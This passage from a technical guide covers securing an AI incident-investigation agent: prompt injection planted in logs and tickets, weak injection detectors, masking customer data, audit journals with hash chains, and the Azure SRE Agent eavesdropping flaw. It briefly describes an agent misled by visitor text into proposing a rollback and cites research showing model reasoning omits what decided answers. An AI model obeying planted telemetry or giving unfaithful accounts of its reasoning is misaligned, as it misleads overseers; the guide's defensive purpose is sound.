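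A separate program can then post the report to a fixed internal ticket. The agent supplies the findings but can't choose the recipient, attach files or add links. Fixing the destination protects the data only if outsiders can't read the ticket. In the Supabase demonstration, the agent wrote to the same ticket it was reading, where the attacker could read what it wrote.

None of this ensures that a proposed repair is sound. *PocketAgents* (2026) describes using ordinary code to check security agents' reports before any action is taken. One check is whether each target named in the report appeared in the telemetry. That catches an invented target but not one that an attacker wrote into the telemetry, and the evaluation didn't cover prompt injection. The shop should check a proposed rollback against its own deployment history and refuse versions with known security flaws. It should also require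 evidence from a source that visitors can't write to, such as the database's connection metrics.

Filters that search for injected text are easier to add because they don't require redesigning the agent. In the telemetry study, however, two of the three detectors caught none of the planted texts, and the third caught 15 percent. None of the three raised false alarms, so a filter may be worth having as a warning, but it can't justify giving an agent both access to private data and a way to send data out.

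### How far logs can be a trusted source

AWS lists four protections against prompt injection in its DevOps Agent: few tools that can change anything, roles that limit the agent's access, models with classifiers that detect injection, and a journal that the agent can't alter. The first protection has been weaker since August 2026 for customers who enable directed actions. The roles keep the agent out of other accounts but don't stop it from misusing data it is allowed to read, and the journal helps only after an attack has happened.

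The classifiers are harder to judge because AWS's security page gives no detection rate for planted telemetry. AWS describes them as part of the models' "AI Safety Level 3" protections, a term from the AI company Anthropic, which designed that level mainly to prevent the theft of its models and their use in developing weapons. The label is therefore weak evidence that the classifiers recognise a false diagnosis in a log.

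On the same page, AWS makes customers responsible for connecting only sources with trusted data that is unlikely to contain an injection. It also tells them to give only trusted users access to the systems that produce logs and tickets. The shop can control who administers its log platform, but its checkout page has to accept requests from strangers, whose text ends up in the logs. An internal payroll system with a dozen users comes closer to meeting AWS's condition, although AWS warns that even authorised users may try to plant instructions in logs or resource tags.

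The shop can get closer to the condition by judging each field separately. The agent can use the timestamp, service name and error code as evidence because the shop's own software writes them. It can receive placeholders for the user-agent and delivery note, which visitors supply. Even a trustworthy error count can reflect an attack, because a visitor can raise it by sending bad requests. The agent should therefore check whether completed payments have also fallen before it looks for a fault in the release.

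## Masking logs before the agent reads them: CloudWatch and OpenTelemetry

AWS doesn't filter personal data from DevOps Agent's summaries and chat answers, and it makes customers responsible for removing such data before they store their logs. AWS can also process the agent's prompts, which may contain that data, outside the Region that stores the logs. For customers in Singapore, Mumbai and São Paulo, it may choose a Region anywhere in the world. To keep its customers' details out of those prompts, the shop has to mask them itself.

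### Three places to mask a value

The shop can mask values in checkout's code or in a collector, a program that gathers logs from many services and forwards them to the log store. It can also store the original values and mask them whenever someone reads a line, or put a masking program between the store and the model.

| Where the masking happens | Who can still see the original | Can someone reveal it later? |
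|---|---|---|
| In checkout or the collector | Checkout, and the collector while it handles the line | No, unless another copy exists |
| In the log store, at reading time | The store, and anyone with a special permission | Yes |
| Between the store and the model | Everyone who can read the store, and the masking program | Yes |

Masking logs early protects against the most people, including a thief who copies the whole log store. *Proteus* (2026), a design for mobile device logs, masks personal data as the device writes each line, because masking it later leaves the original exposed in storage and during collection.

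*SurrogateShield* (2026) masks text just before it reaches the model. It replaces personal values with substitutes, then restores the originals in the model's answer. In its developers' own test of 1,124 queries, no personal value reached the model. If the shop used this method, it would have to restore the values only for engineers allowed to see them, because the agent's answer might go into a ticket. With DevOps Agent, AWS runs the model and reads CloudWatch directly, so the shop could add this kind of masking only by withdrawing the agent's permission to read logs and supplying them through its own MCP server.

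### What CloudWatch recognises

Suppose checkout writes this line during the incident, split here to fit:

```
time=14:06:12 service=checkout error_code=DB_POOL_TIMEOUT
email=ana@example.com order=SO-48210377 token=shoptok_7Qm2xV9c
```

The agent needs the time, service and error code. The access token keeps the customer, Ana, signed in, so anyone who has it could use the shop as her.

In CloudWatch, an administrator can attach a data protection policy to one log group or a whole account. The policy lists data identifiers, each describing one type of sensitive value. According to AWS's *Help protect sensitive log data with masking*, CloudWatch detects these values as each line arrives and by default masks them wherever the line leaves the store. This includes searches, metric filters (which turn matching lines into metrics) and subscription filters (which forward lines to other systems).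 The store keeps the original, and only an identity with the `logs:Unmask` permission can see it.

A policy masks only lines that arrive after it is added. If the shop added one at 14:10, the agent would still see Ana's address in the line from 14:06. The shop could wait until the old lines expire, or send checkout's logs to a new log group that has a policy from the start and let the agent read only that group.

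AWS's *Types of data that you can protect* shows that the identifiers differ in what they need for a match. CloudWatch recognises an email address by itself, but many other types need a keyword, typically within 30 characters. A phone number needs either a nearby word such as "phone" or a country code, so CloudWatch would miss `recipient=5550142230`. CloudWatch matches a postal address only if it includes a place name and a postcode, and only for eight countries. The name identifier matches only full names. A delivery note that says "leave it with Ana at number 14" would therefore stay readable.

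CloudWatch's ready-made identifiers for credentials cover AWS secret access keys and four formats of private key, but not Ana's token. Macie, the AWS service that searches stored files, has a longer list that includes JSON Web Tokens, a common format for access tokens. An administrator who knows Macie could easily assume that CloudWatch detects them too. Prowler, a tool that checks cloud accounts for security problems, suggests a command that uses an identifier named "Credentials". CloudWatch lists "Credentials" as a category, not an identifier, so the command probably fails.

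The shop can describe its own formats with regular expressions, which are patterns for text. AWS's *Custom data identifiers* allows ten per policy, each up to 200 characters long. This policy covers the email address, the order number and the token:

```json
{
  "Name": "checkout-masking",
  "Version": "2021-06-01",
  "Configuration": {
    "CustomDataIdentifier": [
      { "Name": "OrderNumber", "Regex": "SO-[0-9]+" },
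      { "Name": "ShopToken", "Regex": "shoptok_[A-Za-z0-9]+" }
    ]
  },
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "audit",
      "DataIdentifier": [
        "arn:aws:dataprotection::aws:data-identifier/EmailAddress",
        "OrderNumber",
        "ShopToken"
      ],
      "Operation": { "Audit": { "FindingsDestination": {} } }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "mask",
      "DataIdentifier": [
        "arn:aws:dataprotection::aws:data-identifier/EmailAddress",
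        "OrderNumber",
        "ShopToken"
      ],
      "Operation": { "Deidentify": { "MaskConfig": {} } }
    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement counts the values that CloudWatch finds, and the second hides them. According to AWS's *Understanding data protection policies*, the audit operation can also report its findings. The shop could send these reports to another log group, where a sudden series of token findings would show that a release had started logging tokens.

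The sample log entry in AWS's *Handling sensitive log data using Amazon CloudWatch* contains a customer's full name, postal address, email address and card number, but the sample policy masks only card numbers and their security codes. Anyone who copies a sample policy should therefore check that it covers the sensitive data in their own logs.

The masking also depends on the agent's permissions. The agent's role allows it to call `FilterLogEvents`. According to AWS's *View unmasked data*, this call has an option that returns the unmasked data if the caller has the `logs:Unmask` permission. The ready-made policy `CloudWatchLogsFullAccess` includes that permission. The shop should add a statement to the agent's role that denies `logs:Unmask`.

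### Allowed fields in the OpenTelemetry Collector

OpenTelemetry is an open standard with tools for producing and collecting telemetry. Its Collector can run a redaction processor, which removes or masks data before the Collector forwards it. Unlike CloudWatch's policy, the processor can start from a list of what to keep. The shop could configure it like this:

```yaml
processors:
  redaction:
    allow_all_keys: false
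    allowed_keys:
      - time
      - service
      - error_code
      - email
    blocked_values:
      - "[^\\s@]+@[^\\s@]+\\.[A-Za-z]+"
    redact_all_types: true
    hash_function: hmac-sha256
    hmac_key: "${env:REDACTION_SECRET_KEY}"
    summary: debug
```

The processor first deletes every field that "allowed_keys" doesn't name, so the order number and token disappear whatever they look like. It then checks the remaining values against "blocked_values", here a pattern for email addresses, and replaces each match with a hash, or with asterisks if no hash function is set. *Redaction Processor* (2026), the documentation for the April version, says that "allowed_keys" fails closed, so an empty list removes everything. If a developer adds a field called "delivery_note", the processor deletes it until someone adds it to the list. Grafana documents the same order of steps for Alloy, its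 own version of the Collector.

This works only if checkout writes its logs as separate fields. If it writes everything as one sentence, there are no fields to filter with the list, and the shop again depends on patterns. The shop also depends on patterns for any free-text field it has allowed.

By default, OpenTelemetry's redaction processor checks only text values, so it would miss a card number logged as a number. The "redact_all_types" setting makes it check other types too. Allowed values take precedence over blocked ones. The documentation's example pattern for exempting a company's own email addresses begins with ".+", which matches any text before the address, so a customer's address earlier in the same message would probably go unmasked too.

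The documentation lists the processor's log support as alpha, an early stage of development, so the shop should test each new version with made-up values before using it.

With these settings, the line from 14:06 would come out as follows. The hash is invented and shortened, and the last row assumes a masking program that uses numbered substitutes:

| Method | Email address | Order number | Access token | Error code |
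|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ana@example.com | SO-48210377 | shoptok_7Qm2xV9c | DB_POOL_TIMEOUT |
| CloudWatch, email identifier only | `***************` | SO-48210377 | shoptok_7Qm2xV9c | DB_POOL_TIMEOUT |
| CloudWatch, with the shop's own identifiers | `***************` | `***********` | `****************` | DB_POOL_TIMEOUT |
| OpenTelemetry redaction processor | b41f07… | Removed | Removed | DB_POOL_TIMEOUT |
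| Program between store and model | Customer-1 | Order-1 | Removed | DB_POOL_TIMEOUT |

### The same customer, without the name

If asterisks replace customer identifiers, the agent can't tell whether 400 errors came from 400 customers or from one customer retrying repeatedly. *Proteus* makes the same objection to general labels such as "EMAIL_ADDRESS", which remove the link between events.

A plain hash would keep the link, since the same address always produces the same hash, but it protects some values very poorly. There are 10¹⁰ possible ten-digit phone numbers. A computer that hashes 10⁹ guesses a second can try them all in

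10¹⁰ ÷ 10⁹ = 10 seconds

and see which one gives the hash in the log. Email addresses have no fixed length, but an attacker can take guesses from leaked lists, and 100 million addresses would take a tenth of a second.

A keyed hash adds a secret to the calculation:

p = HMAC(k, v)

Here v is the original value, k is a secret key and p is the pseudonym that appears in the log. HMAC is a standard way to combine a key with a hash function. If errors at 14:06 and 14:09 both show b41f07…, the agent can report that they concern the same customer, but it can't test whether that customer is Ana because it doesn't have k. *Redaction Processor* recommends HMAC for values with few possibilities, such as IP addresses, and requires a key of at least 32 bytes for the HMAC version in the shop's settings.

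The agent must not be able to read the key, so the Collector's pod definition should take it from a Kubernetes Secret.

Small differences also break the link. "Ana@example.com" and "ana@example.com" produce unrelated pseudonyms, so checkout should convert addresses to lower case before it logs them.

If several services use the same key, the agent can follow one customer from checkout to the payment service. *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) used a secret this way to give each username or machine name one pseudonym across all its logs. Each pseudonym started with a label such as "user_" to show what kind of value it replaced.

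The longer a pseudonym stays the same, the more it reveals about a person. *Proteus* gives the example of a pseudonym that appears during office hours alongside work activity. For this reason, it encrypts its pseudonyms with keys that change daily. The shop could also change its HMAC key every day, but then the agent couldn't connect the same person's errors from before and after the change.

A keyed hash also doesn't stop someone who can both read the masked logs and use the shop. That person could enter Ana's address in an order that fails, find her pseudonym in the new log entry and look up her earlier errors. The masked logs therefore still need restricted access.

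### How much detectors miss

CloudWatch's identifiers and the Collector's blocked values both depend on recognising sensitive data. Researchers measure how well a detector does this by its recall, the share of sensitive values it finds, and its precision, the share of its matches that are sensitive.

In *SDLog*, Aghili, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 41 patterns from research and three companies on 32,000 log lines from 16 systems. The best overall pattern for IP addresses found 85.1 percent of them. The best one for usernames found 72 percent, and about two-thirds of its matches were wrong. A pattern for MAC addresses, which identify network hardware, found none because it matched only when the address filled the whole line, but it found all of them after a small correction. Their own model found 99.5 percent of sensitive values after training on 100 examples from the logs it would process,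 so the shop would probably benefit from labelling some of its own lines.

Secret scanners can miss a key because of a single character. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, tested three scanners on source code. Gitleaks missed several types of key when the next character was one of eight common ones, including the "&" that separates values in a web address. Logs often contain such addresses. Mishra's own scanner missed the one in 64 keys for the email service SendGrid that end in a hyphen. TruffleHog did not have this problem, but it recognised only six of the ten types of credential when each appeared alone. It did better when related credentials appeared together, so it is more likely to miss a stray key in a log line.

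A scanner that raises few false alarms can still miss most secrets. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) compared nine tools. GitHub's scanner had the highest precision, at 75 percent, but found only 6 percent of the secrets.

How much personal data a detector finds depends heavily on the type of data. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested detectors on scanned documents that contained US Social Security numbers. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detector, found the number in 97 percent of them, compared with 77 percent for Amazon Comprehend and 70 percent for Azure's language service. But in *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual test, Presidio found only 7 percent of the most sensitive details, while the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77 percent.

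In *Mind the Gap* (2026), the tested language model missed 22.3 percent of people's names in unfamiliar data, while Presidio found every Social Security number and IP address. The shop could use fixed patterns for values with a strict format and a language model, preferably one it runs itself, for free text.

A detector that hides too much can also remove evidence. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), about three-quarters of Presidio's matches were wrong, because it flagged mathematical notation as personal data. *SurrogateShield* found that Presidio's date recogniser matched all kinds of dates when the task was to find birthdays. Nearly every log line has a date, so the shop should switch off such a recogniser for timestamps.

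Suppose a detector finds 99 percent of the 20,000 sensitive values in a day of checkout's logs. It leaves

20,000 × (1 − 0.99) = 200

values for the agent to read. The misses may not be scattered evenly, either. A rule that fails before "&" will miss every key that a new error message puts there, so one release could push the number far above 200. None of these studies tested CloudWatch's masking, and the shop can estimate its own rate only by adding invented values to test logs and counting those that stay visible.

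### Protection that doesn't depend on detection

The simplest measure is to return fewer lines. If the 20,000 values arrive evenly over the day, a half-hour search returns about 417 of them, and a detector with 99 percent recall misses about four. The agent's AWS role can limit it to checkout's log group but doesn't restrict the time range, so the broker or proxy has to. Deleting logs sooner also helps, because it leaves fewer lines to search.

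Often the agent needs only a count and doesn't have to read any log lines. A CloudWatch metric filter can count the lines containing the code DB_POOL_TIMEOUT and publish a total for each minute. A proxy could count the distinct pseudonyms to find how many customers had trouble, and return only the total. Counts can still identify people if the groups are small, since one failed order from a village may point to a single household. The proxy could report any count below five as "fewer than five".

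The agent should have no access to customer tables, but it can still see customer data in the logs if checkout records its database queries. A query that looks up Ana's order, for example, contains her details. The OpenTelemetry processor has a setting, "db_sanitizer", that removes the values from a query but keeps its structure, so the agent can see which query was slow without seeing whose order it concerned.

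A secret in a log needs a different response, because masking hides the token from later readers but doesn't stop anyone who has already copied it from using it. The shop should revoke the token at once, before investigating who read the line, and then fix the code that logged it. Cloudflare had to replace the tokens in its stolen support cases for the same reason.

### When the hidden value was the clue

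Like placeholders, masking can hide the cause of a fault. Suppose checkout fails for some orders because their numbers have grown from eight digits to nine, and the delivery company's system accepts only eight. If masking removes the order numbers, the agent can see that some orders fail but not what they have in common, and it might blame the latest release. AWS's post on sensitive logs says that masking can lengthen investigations but gives no measurements.

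The shop can lose less information to masking by logging a harmless property of the hidden value. Checkout could record "order_digits=9", or only the part of an email address after the "@", which would show a fault that affects one email provider. The processor's "debug" summary also adds the names of the removed fields to each line, so the agent could report that it had no order numbers and suggest that an engineer look at an order number. These names can themselves reveal sensitive information, so *Redaction Processor* offers a setting that omits them.

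If the original is still in CloudWatch, an engineer can reveal it with a temporary role. AWS describes the main steps, which the shop could use like this:

1. The engineers' ordinary roles deny "logs:Unmask".
2. The agent gives the time of a failed order and explains which hidden field might matter.
3. An engineer requests the temporary role, gives the incident number as the reason, and receives it for a few minutes after a colleague approves.
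4. The engineer reveals that one line and tells the agent only that the order number has nine digits.
5. The role expires.

AWS's sample query reveals the 20 most recent lines, so the engineer should narrow it to the line they need. No query can reveal values that the Collector deleted. The shop might therefore delete access tokens in the Collector, since no investigation needs a working token, and leave order numbers for CloudWatch to mask.

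CloudTrail records the access. AWS's sample entry contains the role, the time, a pointer to the log line and the field `"unmask": true`, but the session name is only "Participant". The shop should require each engineer's name as the session name so that the entry shows who revealed a customer's details.

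## Recording what the agent read and proposed, and the Azure leak of such a record

Suppose Ana writes to the shop in September to ask whether its agent read her details during the outage on 31 July. CloudTrail can show that the agent searched checkout's logs, but not which lines the search returned. The shop needs the agent journal for that. Because the agent's own side produces the journal, the shop also needs the source logs to check that nothing is missing from it.

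### What DevOps Agent's journal holds

According to AWS, DevOps Agent's journal records every reasoning step and action in an investigation, along with the chat messages from the investigation page, and the agent can't alter it.

AWS's *JournalRecord* lists the fields of an entry: the Agent Space, the execution (one run of the agent), the entry's number, its type, the time, the content and sometimes a user. The content can be any JSON value, so the format doesn't guarantee that an entry contains the exact query or the complete answer. The shop should inspect the entries from a test investigation before relying on them. The entry also has no hash field, so customers have to trust AWS to ensure that nobody has altered it.

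A program can use AWS's *ListJournalRecords* call to fetch the entries for one execution, up to 100 at a time. AWS's security page gives no retention period, so the shop should keep its own copy. AWS sends an event when an investigation completes, fails, times out or is cancelled, and the shop can use any of these events to start the export. Records of unsuccessful runs are worth keeping because a misled agent may never reach a diagnosis.

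The copy should be in a different account from the Agent Space. AWS lists no permission to edit or delete a journal entry, but it lists one to delete an entire Agent Space, and it is unclear whether doing so also deletes the journal.

### What CloudTrail records and leaves out

CloudTrail logs in the account that hosts the Agent Space record requests that people and programs send to the agent. CloudTrail logs in the accounts the agent reads record its requests to AWS services.

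CloudTrail separates management events, which concern a resource as a whole, from data events, which concern what the resource contains. AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* explains that a trail, the setting that saves events to storage, includes management events by default but not data events. AWS charges extra for data events, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. For the shop, the defaults work out roughly like this:

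| What someone reads | Type of event | In the trail by default? |
|---|---|---|
| The order database's settings | Management | Yes |
| Recent changes to the account | Management | Yes |
| Checkout's log lines | Management | Yes, but without the lines |
| Metrics | Data | No |
| A file in S3, such as a database backup | Data | No |
| An item in a DynamoDB table | Data | No |
| Orders, through an ordinary database connection | None | No, because only the database's own audit log can record this |

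The shop should confirm each row with a test read, because AWS can change how it classifies a call. The S3 row matters most because, with the default settings, somebody could copy every nightly backup of the order database without the trail recording it.

An administrator can switch on data events selectively. This selector records the agent's metric reads and nobody else's:

```json
[
  {
    "Name": "Metric reads by the agent",
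    "FieldSelectors": [
      { "Field": "eventCategory", "Equals": ["Data"] },
      { "Field": "resources.type", "Equals": ["AWS::CloudWatch::Metric"] },
      {
        "Field": "userIdentity.arn",
        "StartsWith": [
          "arn:aws:sts::222222222222:assumed-role/checkout-agent/"
        ]
      }
    ]
  }
]
```

Limiting the selector to one identity keeps the cost down, but it would be a mistake for the backups. If they leaked, the shop would need to know everyone who had read them. It couldn't use a record of the agent's reads alone to rule out the agent or find out who was responsible.

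A CloudTrail entry records the caller's identity, the service, the action and its parameters, but usually not the data returned. The entry for a log search looks the same whether AWS returned no lines or 400. Repeating the search later may give a different result because old lines have expired. For S3, the entry includes the number of bytes sent, which may be enough to tell a settings file from a full backup.

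Some sources can record their responses as well as the requests they receive. Kubernetes audit logging has a level called "RequestResponse", which stores the full response to each request. If an administrator used that level for Secrets, the audit log would contain a copy of every password that someone read.

An audit log entry can't identify an agent that shares its API key. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure of 45.6 percent for the share of organisations that run agents on shared keys.

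### The agent's own explanation

The journal may contain a sentence like "Connections have risen since 13:58, so I will check the deployment history." A language model generates that sentence in the same way as the rest of its output, and the sentence may omit what actually led to the next call. It is still better evidence than an explanation written afterward, like the PocketOS agent's "confession", because it is part of the model's input when the model chooses the action.

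In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. These are older models answering exam questions, so the rates may not carry over to a current investigating agent, but the results show that a model's reasoning can leave out what decided its answer. If a visitor's user-agent text suggested the rollback, the agent's reasoning might cite only the connection metrics.

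The shop can test such a suspicion by replaying the investigation with and without the suspect line. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can give different answers to the same input, so the shop has to run each version several times. If the agent proposes the rollback in nine of ten runs with the line and in one of ten without it, the line probably influenced the proposal. To replay the investigation, the shop needs the model's version, its settings and everything it received.

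### The records of the checkout incident

If the shop runs its own agent behind a broker, it can decide what each record contains. The broker is the best place to write most of them, because the agent can't reach a source without it and can't edit its records. This is the record of the log search:

```json
{
  "record": 2,
  "investigation": "checkout-1407",
  "time": "2026-07-31T14:08:11Z",
  "identity": "checkout-agent",
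  "source": "cloudwatch-logs, account 222222222222",
  "query": {
    "action": "FilterLogEvents",
    "log_group": "/shop/checkout",
    "pattern": "ERROR"
  },
  "window": { "from": "13:37", "to": "14:07" },
  "source_request_id": "5f0c-77ab",
  "lines": 139,
  "result_hash": "9e41...",
  "masked": { "email": 139, "order_number": 139, "token": 139 }
}
```

A real investigation number would also include the date, because another alert could arrive at 14:07 the next day. The query has to be the exact request that the broker sent, because a summary such as "searched checkout's errors" wouldn't show whether the search covered half an hour or a month. "source_request_id" is the ID AWS gives the request. It also appears in CloudTrail, so an auditor can match the two entries without guessing from the time.

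The hash covers the masked result that the agent received. The masked counts include only the values the detector found, so they can't show that Ana's name remained in a delivery note. A sudden fall to zero would suggest that masking had stopped working.

The whole investigation produces ten records. The hashes here are invented and shortened:

| No. | Time | Identity | Source and request | Time window | Result hash | Values masked |
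|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:07 | alert-system | Opens the investigation with the alert | 14:05–14:07 | 27bd… | 0 |
| 2 | 14:08 | checkout-agent | CloudWatch: checkout's error lines | 13:37–14:07 | 9e41… | 417 |
| 3 | 14:09 | checkout-agent | CloudWatch: connections and limit of the order database | 13:37–14:09 | c310… | 0 |
| 4 | 14:11 | The shop's GitHub App | GitHub: checkout's deployments | 13:00–14:11 | 58fe… | 0 |
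| 5 | 14:13 | The shop's GitHub App | GitHub: code changed in the 13:58 release | One commit | e06a… | 0 |
| 6 | 14:15 | incident-agent | Kubernetes: versions of checkout's pods | State at 14:15 | 71d9… | 0 |
| 7 | 14:16 | checkout-agent | AWS: the database's settings and changes to them | 13:00–14:16 | 3ab5… | 0 |
| 8 | 14:20 | checkout-agent | Proposes the rollback | | | |
| 9 | 14:22 | maria | Approves the rollback | | | |
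| 10 | 14:29 | deployment-system | Reports the outcome | | | |

The last three records have different fields:

```json
[
  {
    "record": 8,
    "investigation": "checkout-1407",
    "proposal": "Return checkout from 5.3.0 to 5.2.4",
    "evidence": [2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7],
    "refused_requests": []
  },
  {
    "record": 9,
    "investigation": "checkout-1407",
    "approver": "maria",
    "decision": "approved",
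    "proposal_hash": "d402..."
  },
  {
    "record": 10,
    "investigation": "checkout-1407",
    "carried_out_by": "maria",
    "outcome": "5.2.4 running at 14:25, error rate normal at 14:29"
  }
]
```

The "evidence" field points to the reads that support the proposal, so an engineer can open record 3 and check that connections rose after 13:58. Maria's approval includes a hash of the proposal she saw. If somebody later changed the version number in record 8, the hash would no longer match.

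Approvals in a vendor's product may cover different amounts of work. AWS has separate approval types for a single tool call and for a stage of a repair plan or its rollback, and an administrator can give someone permission for only one type. The shop's record should include the type, because "approved" could otherwise mean one command or several.

The broker should write a short record before it sends a request and complete it when the answer arrives. If the broker crashes in between, the unfinished record will show that the agent may have received data. If the broker can't create the record, it should refuse the request.

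### Carrying the investigation number into the source logs

When the broker takes on the agent's AWS role, it can choose a session name and a source identity:

```
aws sts assume-role \
  --role-arn arn:aws:iam::222222222222:role/checkout-agent \
  --role-session-name checkout-1407 \
  --source-identity checkout-1407
```

CloudTrail then includes both values with the log search. These are the relevant fields:

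```json
{
  "eventTime": "2026-07-31T14:08:11Z",
  "eventName": "FilterLogEvents",
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::222222222222:assumed-role/checkout-agent/checkout-1407",
    "sessionContext": { "sourceIdentity": "checkout-1407" }
  },
  "requestParameters": {
    "logGroupName": "/shop/checkout",
    "startTime": 1785505020000,
    "endTime": 1785506820000,
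    "filterPattern": "ERROR"
  },
  "requestID": "5f0c-77ab",
  "responseElements": null
}
```

If a session assumes a second role, the new session can have a different name, but the source identity stays the same. The role's trust policy has to allow "sts:SetSourceIdentity" before the broker can set a source identity. The broker must set both values itself, because an agent that chose its own session name could record its reads under another investigation.

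AWS's service opens the session for DevOps Agent, so the shop may be unable to choose the session name and may have to match entries by role and time. Azure SRE Agent's connection to AWS has the same weakness because all of its investigations share one session name.

Other sources need other methods:

| Source | How to link a request to the investigation |
|---|---|
| GitHub | Save the hash of each installation token with the investigation number |
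| Kubernetes | Request a token for each investigation and save its identifier, which recent versions can include in the audit log |
| A platform that logs the text of queries | Have the broker add the number as a comment in the query |
| A service the shop wrote itself | Send the number in a header and log it there |
| A source with none of these | Match the identity, the exact query and the time |

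The last method fails if two investigations run at once and send similar queries. The broker could give each investigation a different account on that source, or let only one use the source at a time. Making investigations wait would delay somebody during an outage, so a few spare read-only accounts are probably better.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

The shop designed its own record format. OpenTelemetry defines common names for some of the same information, which makes it easier to view different agents in one tool. These names build on traces, which record each operation as a "span" with a start, an end and named attributes. The conventions for generative AI were still marked as under development in early 2026, so the names may change.

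An investigation appears as an "invoke_agent" span. Inside it, each call to the language model has a "chat" span and each tool call an "execute_tool" span. The log search could have these attributes:

```yaml
gen_ai.operation.name: execute_tool
gen_ai.agent.name: checkout-agent
gen_ai.conversation.id: checkout-1407
gen_ai.tool.name: search_logs
gen_ai.tool.call.id: call-2
shop.result_hash: 9e41...
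shop.values_masked: 417
```

The first five names come from the conventions. The shop added the last two because the conventions have no standard place for a result hash, the number of masked values or an approver.

By default, OpenTelemetry leaves out prompts, tool arguments and tool results because they may be sensitive, so the trace shows that the agent used "search_logs" at 14:08 but not what it searched for. A developer can include this content in the span, or store it elsewhere and include only a reference.

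Companies often keep only a sample of their traces, perhaps one in ten, and a busy Collector can drop spans. Incomplete traces are acceptable for finding slow requests, but an auditor can't accept a record that omits nine reads out of ten. The shop could use traces for its dashboards and send all the broker's records to separate storage.

### A chain of hashes

Someone with access to that storage could still change a record. A hash chain makes such changes visible by including the previous hash in each new one:

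hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is record i, hᵢ is its hash, ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. For the last three records of the checkout incident, the broker calculates

h₈ = H(h₇ ‖ r₈)
h₉ = H(h₈ ‖ r₉)
h₁₀ = H(h₉ ‖ r₁₀)

Suppose somebody later replaces "maria" with "jon" in record 9 to hide who approved the rollback. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets these values, again invented:

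| Record | Stored hash | Recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 8: proposal | 4c1a… | 4c1a… |
| 9: approval | b7e9… | 5f20… |
| 10: outcome | 09d3… | e814… |

The first mismatch is at record 9, so the change begins there. A mismatch also appears if someone inserts or moves a record, or removes one from the middle of the chain.

A hash chain alone doesn't reveal every change. Anyone can calculate a hash, so a person who can rewrite the whole file can change record 9, recalculate h₉ and h₁₀, and leave a chain with no mismatch. They can also delete records 9 and 10, leaving a chain that ends at record 8. To detect either, the shop has to keep a copy of the latest hash where the broker and its administrators can't change it. If that copy is 09d3… and the chain now ends in another value, somebody has changed or shortened it. If the shop makes a copy every minute, only the latest minute's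 records are unprotected.

If each investigation had its own chain, somebody could also delete an entire investigation and its chain undetected. Using one chain for all investigations avoids this, as does a list, kept elsewhere, of every investigation's latest hash.

A hash shows that a record changed but can't restore what it contained. For that, the shop needs write-once storage, which prevents a file from being overwritten or deleted before a set date. In S3 this is called Object Lock. Even the account's most powerful user can't bypass the lock in "compliance" mode, but users with a specific permission can in "governance" mode. AWS suggests keeping gateway logs in a separate AWS account to make them easier to search. This also prevents an administrator of the production account from deleting them.

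CloudTrail has a similar protection that an administrator can turn on. Every hour it produces a signed file with the hashes of the new log files and a link to the previous hour's file.

Neither a hash chain nor write-once storage can reveal an event that nobody recorded. If a fault caused the broker to fail to record a read at 14:12, it would give the next read the next number and the chain would still verify. Only the source log could reveal the missing read, and only if it includes reads. This is another reason to switch on data events for the most sensitive stores.

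### The Azure stream that strangers could watch

In 2026, the security company Enclave AI found that outsiders could watch Azure SRE Agent work. The flaw, CVE-2026-32173, exposed a live stream of the agent's activity, which carried much the same information as an agent journal. It is separate from the authorization flaw that Microsoft disclosed in August.

Network World's *Azure SRE Agent flaw lets outsiders silently eavesdrop on enterprise cloud operations* (2026) summarises the report by Enclave's researcher, Yanir Tsarimi. The agent sent its activity through an address called "/agentHub", which required a token from Entra ID to connect. But Microsoft had registered the application as multi-tenant, so an account in any tenant (one organisation's directory in Entra ID) could obtain a token for the hub.

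The hub checked whether the token was valid, V, and whether it was meant for the hub, A. It didn't check whether the caller belonged to the same tenant as the agent, T, or had a role on that agent, R. In short, it applied the first condition when it needed the second:

V ∧ A

V ∧ A ∧ T ∧ R

After that, the hub sent every event to everyone connected. An outsider received the users' questions, the agent's answers and reasoning, and every command with its full arguments and output. In Enclave's test environment, the output of a routine agent task included deployment credentials for live web applications.

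The attacker needed the agent's subdomain, which Enclave described as predictable, and about 15 lines of Python. PointGuard AI's *A Token Gap Let Outsiders Eavesdrop on Azure’s SRE Agent (CVE-2026-32173)* adds that the researcher used a free Azure account. If the shop had used the agent then, someone at an unrelated company could have watched the checkout investigation from the first query to the proposed rollback. A Reader role would have limited what the agent could read, but it would not have kept outsiders from watching the investigation.

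MITRE's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record of the flaw, describes it as improper authentication in the agent's gateway. Microsoft reserved the record's number on 10 March, the day the agent became generally available, and published the record on 2 April. Enclave's report followed on 20 April. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

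The severity score is 8.6 out of 10 in MITRE's record and 7.5 in a copy of Microsoft's advisory. They differ because only MITRE's score counts effects beyond the gateway. The higher score seems more apt, because credentials in the stream could give access to other systems.

The record lists no known exploitation, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because Tsarimi says a connection left no trace the victim could see. Customers couldn't detect a listener or work out afterwards what it had received. Any remaining evidence would be on Microsoft's servers. Enclave advises organisations that used the agent during its preview to treat that period as potentially exposed and to review any credentials and other sensitive data that passed through it. For credentials, that should mean replacing them.

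### Rules for the record itself

Alexander Hagenah, a security researcher at the financial infrastructure company SIX, told Network World that the flaw was like "watching a privileged operator think out loud". An attacker who breaks into a company normally has to work out how its systems fit together, but an investigating agent has already collected that information in one place. A stored journal also contains this information, so it needs protection even if every source behind it is secure.

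#### Who can read it

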